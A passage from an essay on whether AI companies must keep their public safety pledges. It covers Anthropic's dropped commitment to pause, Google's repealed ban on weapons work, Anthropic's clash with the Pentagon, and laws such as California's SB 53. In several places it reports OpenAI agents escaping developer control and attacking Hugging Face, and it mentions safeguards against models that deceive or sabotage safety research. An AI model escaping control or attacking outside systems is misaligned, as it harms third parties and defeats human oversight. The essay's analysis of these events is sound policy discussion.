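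Competition resembles the longer voyage more than the King's illness. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and had explained why their behaviour would not excuse its own. It says it also recognised that one company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed. Someone who foresees a difficulty and makes the promise anyway usually accepts the risk. A builder who promises to finish by June, knowing that May is often wet, is still responsible if rain delays the work. Anthropic could have made its pledge depend on government help, but it did not.

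Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make a catastrophe more likely. If so, keeping its pledge would endanger the people the pledge was meant to protect. That is a different kind of reason from lost sales, which would be no excuse because Anthropic had promised to plan its finances for a pause. Similarly, someone who has promised to keep a door locked for a family's safety should open it if the house catches fire, without needing to ask, because the family would want him to.

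This is the best argument for letting competition excuse a company, but it depends on the circumstances when the company would have to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic was still predicting those circumstances. One of its reasons, the lack of government action, has since weakened, because the US government now in effect approves new models before their release. An obstacle that may disappear is a reason to suspend a promise rather than cancel it. A borrower who loses his job can fairly ask to suspend his payments, but he should resume them when he finds work.

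### "Someone else will do it anyway"

If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model regardless, a company may think that releasing its own does no harm. Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He took it seriously, because refusing to take part in something harmful may leave you blameless without helping any of the victims. But he also showed how it can go wrong, using an example in which 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Later they return, and each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each can now say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

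An AI company can make the same mistake if it looks only at the risk it adds. Suppose that Anthropic and three rivals each have a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. All the figures here are invented.

| | Risk from each rival | Risk from Anthropic | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 2% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Anthropic pauses and its rivals stay the same | 2% | 0% | 5.9% |
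| Anthropic pauses and its rivals become more dangerous | 3% | 0% | 8.7% |

Anthropic adds 1.9 percentage points to a risk of 5.9% by going ahead, and each of its three rivals can say the same about itself. If all four go ahead because their own contributions are small, the public faces a risk of 7.8%.

Anthropic's fear is closer to the last row, in which its pause lets less careful companies set the pace. In this example, pausing does more harm than good if it raises the risk from each rival from 2% to more than about 2.7%, an increase of a third. Anthropic did not estimate the size of this effect when it announced the change. If its own model were only half as dangerous as the others, an increase of about a sixth would be enough, so the argument against pausing is stronger for a careful company. But the old pledge required a pause only when Anthropic's safeguards weren't good enough, and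 in that situation it could least claim to be more careful than its rivals.

The argument also depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist could get the same help from any of four models, withdrawing one would hardly reduce the risk. But a model that escapes its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, adds just as much risk even if other models might also escape.

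Glover pointed out that a refusal can also influence other people. One success Anthropic claims for its policy is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed, and worry that some will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If Anthropic's example encouraged others to be more careful, the company can't assume that abandoning the pledge will have no effect on them.

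Even if releasing a model added no risk, that would answer only the complaint about harm, not the complaint about a broken pledge. A doctor who has promised not to discuss a patient's illness isn't free to do so just because a gossiping colleague is about to reveal it anyway. The patient would be no worse off, but the doctor would be breaking a promise that her colleague never made.

### What a company owes when it breaks its word

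Owens's point that a justified breach can still wrong the promisee applies here too. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930), someone who misses a trivial appointment with a friend to help accident victims still has a duty to make it up to the friend. So even if Anthropic was right to drop its pledge, it may owe something to the people it made the pledge to.

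Anthropic first owed the people relying on its pledge advance notice of the change. Version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic announced it. The company had been discussing the change for a year, and Karnofsky had shown drafts to some people privately, but the public had no chance to object before the old pledge was replaced. Since the situation Anthropic feared had not arisen, it could have published a draft and waited three months without losing much. Officials who had been counting on the pledge could have asked what would replace it, and employees could have decided whether they still wanted to work there.

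Anthropic explained itself better, giving detailed reasons and admitting that parts of its original plan had failed. But its announcement doesn't mention pausing. It describes the change as separating the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, so readers had to compare the old and new policies to see what Anthropic had dropped. Karnofsky was more direct, calling the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version.

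Repair is harder, because money can't compensate the public for the loss of a safety pledge, but the company can offer other protection. The Risk Reports are a serious attempt to do this. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Williams and Freund say no other leading AI company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic still writes the reports, decides what to redact and judges its own progress, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

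The replacement is weaker than the old escape clause in one respect. If Anthropic had used the old clause, it would have had to invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate AI. Under version 3.0, if it relies on the argument about competitors, it only has to describe what it did to encourage regulation, even if it did very little. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should campaign harder for strong rules because, by its own reasoning, only collective action can solve the problem.

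Anthropic may owe more to employees who joined because of the pledge. It can't give back the years they spent there, but it could let them leave without losing shares they would have received by staying. That would cost little if Karnofsky is right that few people relied on the pledge.

### Whether a company should tie its own hands

People who want AI companies to make strict pledges often have the story of Ulysses in mind. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged for release. Similarly, these people expect a company with a valuable new model to find reasons to release it, and they want the company to commit itself while it can still think clearly. A pledge that lapses when competition becomes fierce would fail in the situation it was meant for.

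The economist Thomas Schelling described another advantage of self-binding in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Giving up options can change what other people do. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy it will not retreat. Schelling also imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but is afraid the victim will go to the police. The victim would promise to keep quiet, but needs some way to make the kidnapper believe him. AI companies may be in a similar position, each willing to slow down if it could trust the others to do so.

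But Schelling's reasoning favours a conditional pledge. Anthropic's rivals gain nothing by stopping if it has promised to stop whatever happens, but they have a reason to stop if its promise depends on their doing so. Anthropic's new commitment to match its competitors' safeguards is a step in this direction, though it applies only to extremely capable models and leaves Anthropic to judge whether its competitors have done enough. Karnofsky doubts that any such arrangement would work now, because he thinks some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

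Anthropic's pledge to pause never really bound the company, because its board could vote to release it and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had only a right to be consulted. A company that seriously wants to bind itself has to give someone else a say, for example by signing an agreement that it can't weaken its safeguards without the consent of an independent body.

Karnofsky believes that strict commitments are harder to get right than he once thought. The old policy led staff to focus on preventing the theft of model weights, and he worries that they neglected more ordinary security work as a result. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. But his best example of the policy's success comes from the stricter period, when Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons and failing to do so could have stopped a launch. He thinks people acted mostly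 to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public goal, and only partly because of the threat of a pause. If he is right, the Roadmap should work nearly as well as the old policy did.

Supporters of self-binding have to show that a company can describe in advance when it ought to stop. Karnofsky accepts that a company might sometimes be right to pause alone, but has very little confidence that he could write down when. This is a real difficulty, but Anthropic's experience suggests that it can sometimes be overcome. The company described the Level 3 dangers in 2023, revised the details, and applied the safeguards in 2025, when it could no longer rule those dangers out.

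Supporters of flexibility have to show that a company with no duty to stop will sometimes stop anyway, even when stopping is expensive. The Roadmap provides little evidence of this so far. Within six weeks of publishing it, Anthropic reported meeting two of its goals by launching some security research projects and finishing an internal report, neither of which required it to delay a model. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest planned training run after the attack on Hugging Face is somewhat better evidence, but its agents' actions were already public by then. A company delaying a profitable model because of a danger that only its own staff had noticed would be more convincing.

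## Limits on military use at Google and Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the US military's use of its models, although the government was threatening to blacklist it. That same week, it dropped its pledge to pause. A year earlier, Google had faced no such threat when it deleted a published rule against building AI for weapons. It is debatable whether either company had made a promise, although Google seems to have broken one and Anthropic seems to have kept one.

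### Google's rule against weapons

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. In early 2018 Google's staff discovered that the company was working on it. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the work and to publish and enforce a policy that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract.

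Six days later Pichai published *AI at Google: our principles* (2018). The applications that Google "will not pursue" included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. He called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and affect business decisions. But he gave the protesters less than they had asked for, since Google would go on working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. He also wrote of "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

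The rule had some effect. In October 2018 Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the security certifications it needed.

On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles with no list of forbidden applications. They commit the company to "appropriate human oversight" and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, defended the new principles in a blog post with James Manyika, another senior executive. They described a global competition for leadership in AI, argued that "democracies should lead in AI development", and called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security. They did not explain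 why Google had removed the ban on weapons specifically. Parul Koul, president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Wired that Google had dropped its commitment without asking its employees or the public.

Google has since expanded its military work. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) named Google as one of eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

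*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese article about a BBC investigation, reports that Google's contract allows any lawful government purpose and forbids domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only when they lack appropriate human oversight and control. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI and seemed to know little about it. Google replied that it reviews all its public-sector contracts in the same way and applies its AI principles to them.

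### Promises to oneself

Google could argue that the 2018 rule was a company policy, which it had made for itself and could therefore repeal. On this view, the rule was at most a promise Google had made to itself, and many philosophers doubt that such promises are possible.

Marcus Singer's *On Duties to Oneself* (1959) restates Hobbes's argument that a promise to oneself does not seem to create an obligation. If I promise myself to give up smoking, I can release myself from the promise whenever I want a cigarette.

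One response is to accept the argument and say that promises to ourselves are really resolutions. Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms in order to withstand a temptation she expects later. Reconsidering it merely because the temptation has arrived is irrational. Google knew in 2018 that military contracts were lucrative and that its rivals wanted them. On this account, if Google changed its mind for those reasons, it was weak-willed but wronged nobody, like a smoker who resolves to quit and then gives in.

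Another response treats the person who made the promise and the same person later on as two different people. The Google of 2018 might then have a claim against the Google of 2025. But the earlier self no longer exists, so it can't insist on anything. This response also gives past managers the kind of authority over present ones that Jefferson and Paine objected to.

Daniel Muñoz argues in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020) that people can release themselves from a duty to themselves but are bound by it until they do. Similarly, a lender can forgive a debt at any time, but the borrower owes the money until then. Muñoz's argument suits companies especially well, because a company can release itself only through people with the authority to change its rules. A Google sales manager who agreed in 2022 to supply targeting software for missiles would have broken a rule that she had no power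 to cancel. Google's leaders did have that power, and they openly repealed the rule in 2025. If Google had bound only itself, it was free to do so.

### What Google owed its employees

Google's staff, however, had asked for the rule. Google knew they wanted an assurance about weapons, and Pichai published one while some of them were resigning. This is close to the situation Scanlon describes, in which one person deliberately assures another of something she wants to be assured of. An employee who was thinking of leaving in May 2018 but stayed because of the principles had a good claim to be a promisee, even though Pichai was also addressing the public.

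Google's best reply is that Pichai had said its approach might change. The employee could reasonably have taken this to mean a better definition of a weapon, or an exception for systems that shoot down missiles, but she had less reason to expect Google to delete the whole list. But the principles were supposed to change as Google learned, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 convinced many people that democracies need advanced weapons. Google could have made that argument to the people it had reassured in 2018. Instead, it published only a general post about competition and democratic values.

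Employees who joined Google partly because of the ban may also have a claim. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 after three years, so she had joined while the ban was in force. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over the company's existing military contracts, not over fears of an AI apocalypse. She stayed for about twenty months after the repeal, but that doesn't show that she accepted it, since an employee may wait to see what the company does before she gives up her salary. People who joined after the February 2025 repeal can't complain that Google broke the 2018 rule, though they can still object to the contracts.

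DeepMind's leaders may have received a more definite promise when Google bought the laboratory in 2014. Time reported in 2024 that Google had promised them that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or surveillance purposes. Hassabis, one of those leaders, signed the 2025 post defending the new principles. Although he could give up his own claim to the promise, he could not release Google from its obligations to the engineers he had hired since the sale.

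None of this gave employees a permanent veto over Google's business. Google could meet most of its obligation to them by announcing the change in advance, hearing their objections, explaining why it had to drop the weapons ban, and letting them refuse military work without damaging their careers. It also owed them honest answers afterwards. Alex Turner, a former researcher, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon, and that Google then quietly signed. If so, the staff had received a second assurance, more direct than the first. Turner also reports that Hassabis insisted the AI principles "haven't changed". This could be literally true if he was comparing them with the 2025 version, but it is unlikely to have reassured anyone who remembered the 2018 version.

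People who think a company has broken its word to them should at least be able to say so. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she is not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues fear retaliation. Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Those channels may protect current employees, but they don't help someone who has left and wants to tell the public why.

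### What Anthropic refused

The US military began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down. The terms for military use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

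Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused two days later. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different kind of reason for each limit. He wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital, and said he had offered to help the Department make them more reliable. He called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The Department had sent new wording, but Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said it made "virtually no progress" on either limit.

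Legally, each limit was a promise to Anthropic by the military's suppliers, who had agreed not to use Claude in these ways. Anthropic could have released them from it but chose not to. So when Anthropic refused Hegseth, it was not keeping a promise of its own, unless it had separately promised somebody that it would never give up the limits. The closest to such a promise is Amodei's statement that Anthropic "will not knowingly provide" a product that endangers American troops and civilians. Even that would allow Anthropic to supply autonomous weapons once they were safe enough.

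Anthropic showed that it would act on a conviction even when this was expensive. It told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. This is some evidence of how it might treat its promises, but a company can act on its convictions and still fail to keep a promise.

Anthropic's terms were also hard to enforce. The company could not see what the military asked Claude or shut Claude down, so it had to trust the military to follow them, as Google does. The main difference is that Anthropic's terms ruled out the two uses, while Google's allow them with "appropriate" oversight. If Kirsch is right, the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

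### The government's response and the two court cases

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk. The day after he signed the designation, one of his under-secretaries emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

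Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a military system. She wrote that the Department could choose another supplier but could not ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

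The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The second law covers any person who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military needs new versions. The majority also decided that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

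Both rulings stand for now, so the Department can keep Claude out of its systems, but the wider ban is unlawful. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had planned to move all its classified work off Claude by that month. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Vincent reported later that month that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens every defence contractor. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case.

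The courts had to decide what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to drop a limit on military use, which doesn't settle whether Anthropic was right to set one. But the government's threats affect how much blame Anthropic would have deserved if it had given in. A company that abandons a principle because the state threatens to ruin it has an excuse that Google did not have in 2025.

### Whether a supplier should decide

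Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and said that the President and the American people should make those decisions, "not unelected tech executives". There is a serious argument behind the insults. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they can't remove Amodei. If every supplier attached its own moral conditions, a general might have to check with a dozen companies before defending a city. And if Anthropic thinks the surveillance laws are out of date, it can try to persuade Congress to change them, as any citizen can.

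Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Anthropic was deciding only what it would sell. The drug company Pfizer made a similar choice in 2016, when it tightened its controls to keep its products out of executions. Elected legislatures had made those executions lawful, and Pfizer's refusal to supply them did not give it control of the justice system. Anthropic also offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Hegseth told the company that he had plenty to choose from.

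That defence depends on there being other suppliers, and eight companies did sign. If all the leading AI companies had agreed to refuse, they would have settled a question of military policy among themselves, and Hegseth's complaint would have been much stronger.

A supplier can also interfere too much in how a customer uses its product. The under-secretary, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. During an attack, that would give the company something like a veto. A fixed limit that both sides know in advance is much easier to reconcile with democratic control, because the Department can plan around it. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

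The argument from democracy also holds only if voters approve of whatever is lawful. But Congress has never voted to let AI compile files on millions of Americans, and the practice would be lawful mainly because legislators did not foresee it. A company that declines to take part leaves Congress free to authorise the practice and the government free to find someone else.

Even so, the argument gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. A company that promises never to build weapons can't know whether its country will be invaded in ten years. Google's 2018 rule made no allowance for that. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons did, because it applied only until the technology became reliable.

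### Promises to do wrong

Most philosophers think that a promise to do something wrong does not bind. If a man takes money and promises to kill his neighbour, his client gains no right to the killing. A common explanation is that a promise gives someone else a choice that belonged to the promisor, and nobody has a right to choose murder. But Margaret Gilbert thinks that even a wicked agreement creates an obligation between the people who made it, though morality requires them to break it.

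The Trump administration and Anthropic could both appeal to this principle. In Trump's view, Anthropic's "selfishness" put American lives at risk. If it is wrong to withhold a lawful tool from soldiers, a company's promise to withhold it is not binding. But if Anthropic is right that AI can't yet choose targets safely, it is wrong to supply it for that purpose, and a promise to allow "all lawful uses" would not oblige a company to do so. The principle can't settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about which act is wrong.

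Hassabis and Manyika argued that military work can be good. But people can bind themselves not to do good or harmless things. Someone who promises her husband to give up mountain rescue has to keep her word, even though mountain rescue is admirable. To justify dropping its 2018 rule against building weapons on this ground, Google would have to show that refusing to build them had become wrong. That would be hard to show while other companies were willing to build them. It might be easier in a war that the country could not win without Google.

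An "all lawful uses" contract is harder to judge, because a company that signs one does not promise to do any specific wrong. It lets the military choose the uses. Most will be harmless, such as summarising reports or planning deliveries, but the company can foresee that some may not be. A company that would refuse a particular use should say so before it signs, while the military can still find another supplier.

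## Laws that turn pledges into duties

Google had no legal duty to explain why it deleted its rule against building weapons. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and give reasons when they change it, though they still decide what to put in it.

### What California requires

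California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would escape these duties, so a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

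The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it revises the framework. The statute doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or how strong the safeguards must be.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. When it releases a new model, it must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and their results.

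The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk roughly means a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

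Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law, but the penalty clause doesn't cover it. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while revising the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

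So SB 53 legally requires a company to publish a framework, follow its current version and be honest about doing so. It doesn't require the company to leave any particular promise in it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

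### Weakening a framework before a release

Suppose the imaginary company that pledged not to release any model that fails test T is a large frontier developer, and its framework contains the pledge. On 1 March its new model fails. On 3 March its board changes the framework so that a model that fails T needs only closer monitoring. On 5 March the company publishes the new text and explains that its competitors already sell similar models. On 10 March it releases the model, along with a report that gives the test result.

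The company has probably not broken SB 53, because it followed the framework in force on the day of the release, published the change in time and told the truth. The statute requires a justification for the change but sets no standard for its quality.

The company would have broken the law if it had reported that the model passed, waited two months to publish the change to its framework, or released the model on 2 March, before making that change. If its explanation about competitors was not the real one, the attorney general might argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages risk, though that would be harder to prove.

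The result would also be different if the framework had promised three months' notice of any change. A framework must describe how the developer will revise it, and the developer must comply with the framework, so a release on 10 March would probably be illegal. A company can therefore use SB 53 to bind itself. It could still repeal the notice period, but would have to wait three months first.

The company's moral position is worse than its legal one, because it told the public that it would not release a model that failed T and changed its mind only when a model failed. Outsiders at least know what it did and can criticise it, which might not have been possible before SB 53.

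### Two complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI says it is confident it has complied, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the accusations.

An early complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as high. Its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy older than the law, required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not apply them. It said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous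 to him.

Under Paley's rule, OpenAI had to follow the framework in the sense it believed readers had understood. OpenAI clarified the framework's meaning in a report published with the model, so the clarification can't show how readers had understood it before then. If a court still accepted the defence, companies would have a reason to write vague frameworks and explain them only when a model was ready to sell.

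In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It sets out three tiers of risk in each of three areas: hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers harmful manipulation, but without tiers, because OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released several models, including GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had instead rated them under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

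This complaint looks stronger. In the new framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates the risk of losing control of a model and documents the results in model reports. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of such assessments. OpenAI can plausibly say that its older ratings for hacking and weapons are the same assessments under another name, but it can't make that argument about loss of control if it has published no rating for that risk.

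### New York, the EU and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened its registration portal for developers in November 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), notes that California's SB 53 inspired both this law and one in Illinois. The Illinois law will start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's rules about following a framework, changing it and describing it honestly are close to California's.

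Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, and Meta refused. But the AI Act requires every developer of a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model to assess and reduce severe risks, whether or not it signs. Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | Usually more than 10²⁵ |
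| Revenue of developers that need a framework | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
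| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The company whose model failed T would face greater legal risk in the EU. Under the code, it would have to give regulators its revised framework and explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. The European Commission could reject that explanation, because the AI Act imposes the duty to reduce severe risks, and a company can't change that duty by rewriting its framework. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

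However, the European public may see less than Californians do, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this helps to manage the risks. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports are exempt from public records laws in both New York and California. Outsiders will therefore depend heavily on officials to use the information companies give them. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's AI safety law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

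Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked for a bill to replace them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress has not passed such a bill. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so companies could lose their legal duty to follow their frameworks, though they would still have promised the public to follow them.

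### The older law against deception

Before SB 53, someone who wanted to sue over a broken public pledge usually had to rely on consumer law, which forbids deceptive business practices. Under a test the US Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1983, the agency has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. The test under California's Unfair Competition Law is similarly whether a business practice is likely to deceive the public.

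False advertising law works well for claims about what a company is doing now. If a developer says "outside experts test every model before release" and nobody tested the last two, its own records prove that the statement was false. A Californian sued Nike under this kind of law after the company publicly defended conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled that such statements could count as advertising, so the suit could go ahead. The two sides settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

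A pledge about the future is harder to attack, because a company's later change of mind doesn't mean the pledge was false when it was written. If a company wrote "Outside experts will test every model" and then didn't follow through, an official would have to show that it never meant to, or that it had no reasonable basis for saying it would. Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge, remarked in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion. But intent is difficult to prove, and few executives leave private notes as revealing as Greg Brockman's.

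This helps explain why California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack focuses on existing safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, even though its precautions were inadequate. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise if it can prove those assurances were misleading when OpenAI gave them.

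Consumer law can also sometimes hold a company to a promise it has changed. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, had told customers that it would not share their personal information. It later rented the information to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair, and the company settled. Those customers had provided their information because of the promise, but most of the people an AI safety pledge protects have given the company nothing, and many have never heard of it.

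SB 53 avoids these difficulties. The attorney general only has to show that the company had a rule in force and didn't follow it. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a customer was misled or prove what the company intended when it wrote its framework.

### Whether the legal duty replaces the promise

A company might argue that these laws have settled what it owes the public. California's legislators could have barred companies from revising their frameworks but chose to allow it. On this view, a company that changes a pledge within the rules has done everything the public's representatives asked.

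But legal permission to do something doesn't release people from a promise not to do it. Adultery is legal in most countries, but people still expect spouses to keep their wedding vows. No clause in SB 53 releases companies from earlier pledges, and California couldn't release them on behalf of people elsewhere. The state's legislators also seem to have expected companies to do more than obey the law, since they wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

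The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the law leaves out. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI still owed Hugging Face an explanation and help, even if the law didn't require a report. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but now seems to agree that it is too narrow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says that the company has asked the state to extend the law to models still in training.

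The law strengthens the moral obligation in one way. A company's claim that its safety framework only describes its current plans is less believable when the company knows that it must obey the framework and that the public expects it to. The company can still change the document, but it can hardly say that nobody should have relied on it in the meantime.

A small penalty may encourage the conduct it is meant to deter. In an experiment, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini arranged for six Israeli day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. About twice as many parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for, and the number didn't fall when the centres dropped the fine. A large company might likewise see $1 million as the price of ignoring its framework. Companies have more to lose than those parents did, including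 their reputations, but their managers could take such a small penalty as a sign that the rule isn't very important.

### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

If breaking a pledge is expensive, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to make fewer pledges. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* similarly complained that the ban on misleading statements makes it safest for a company not to talk about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exemption should reassure honest speakers, but an executive may not want to have to prove her good faith in court.

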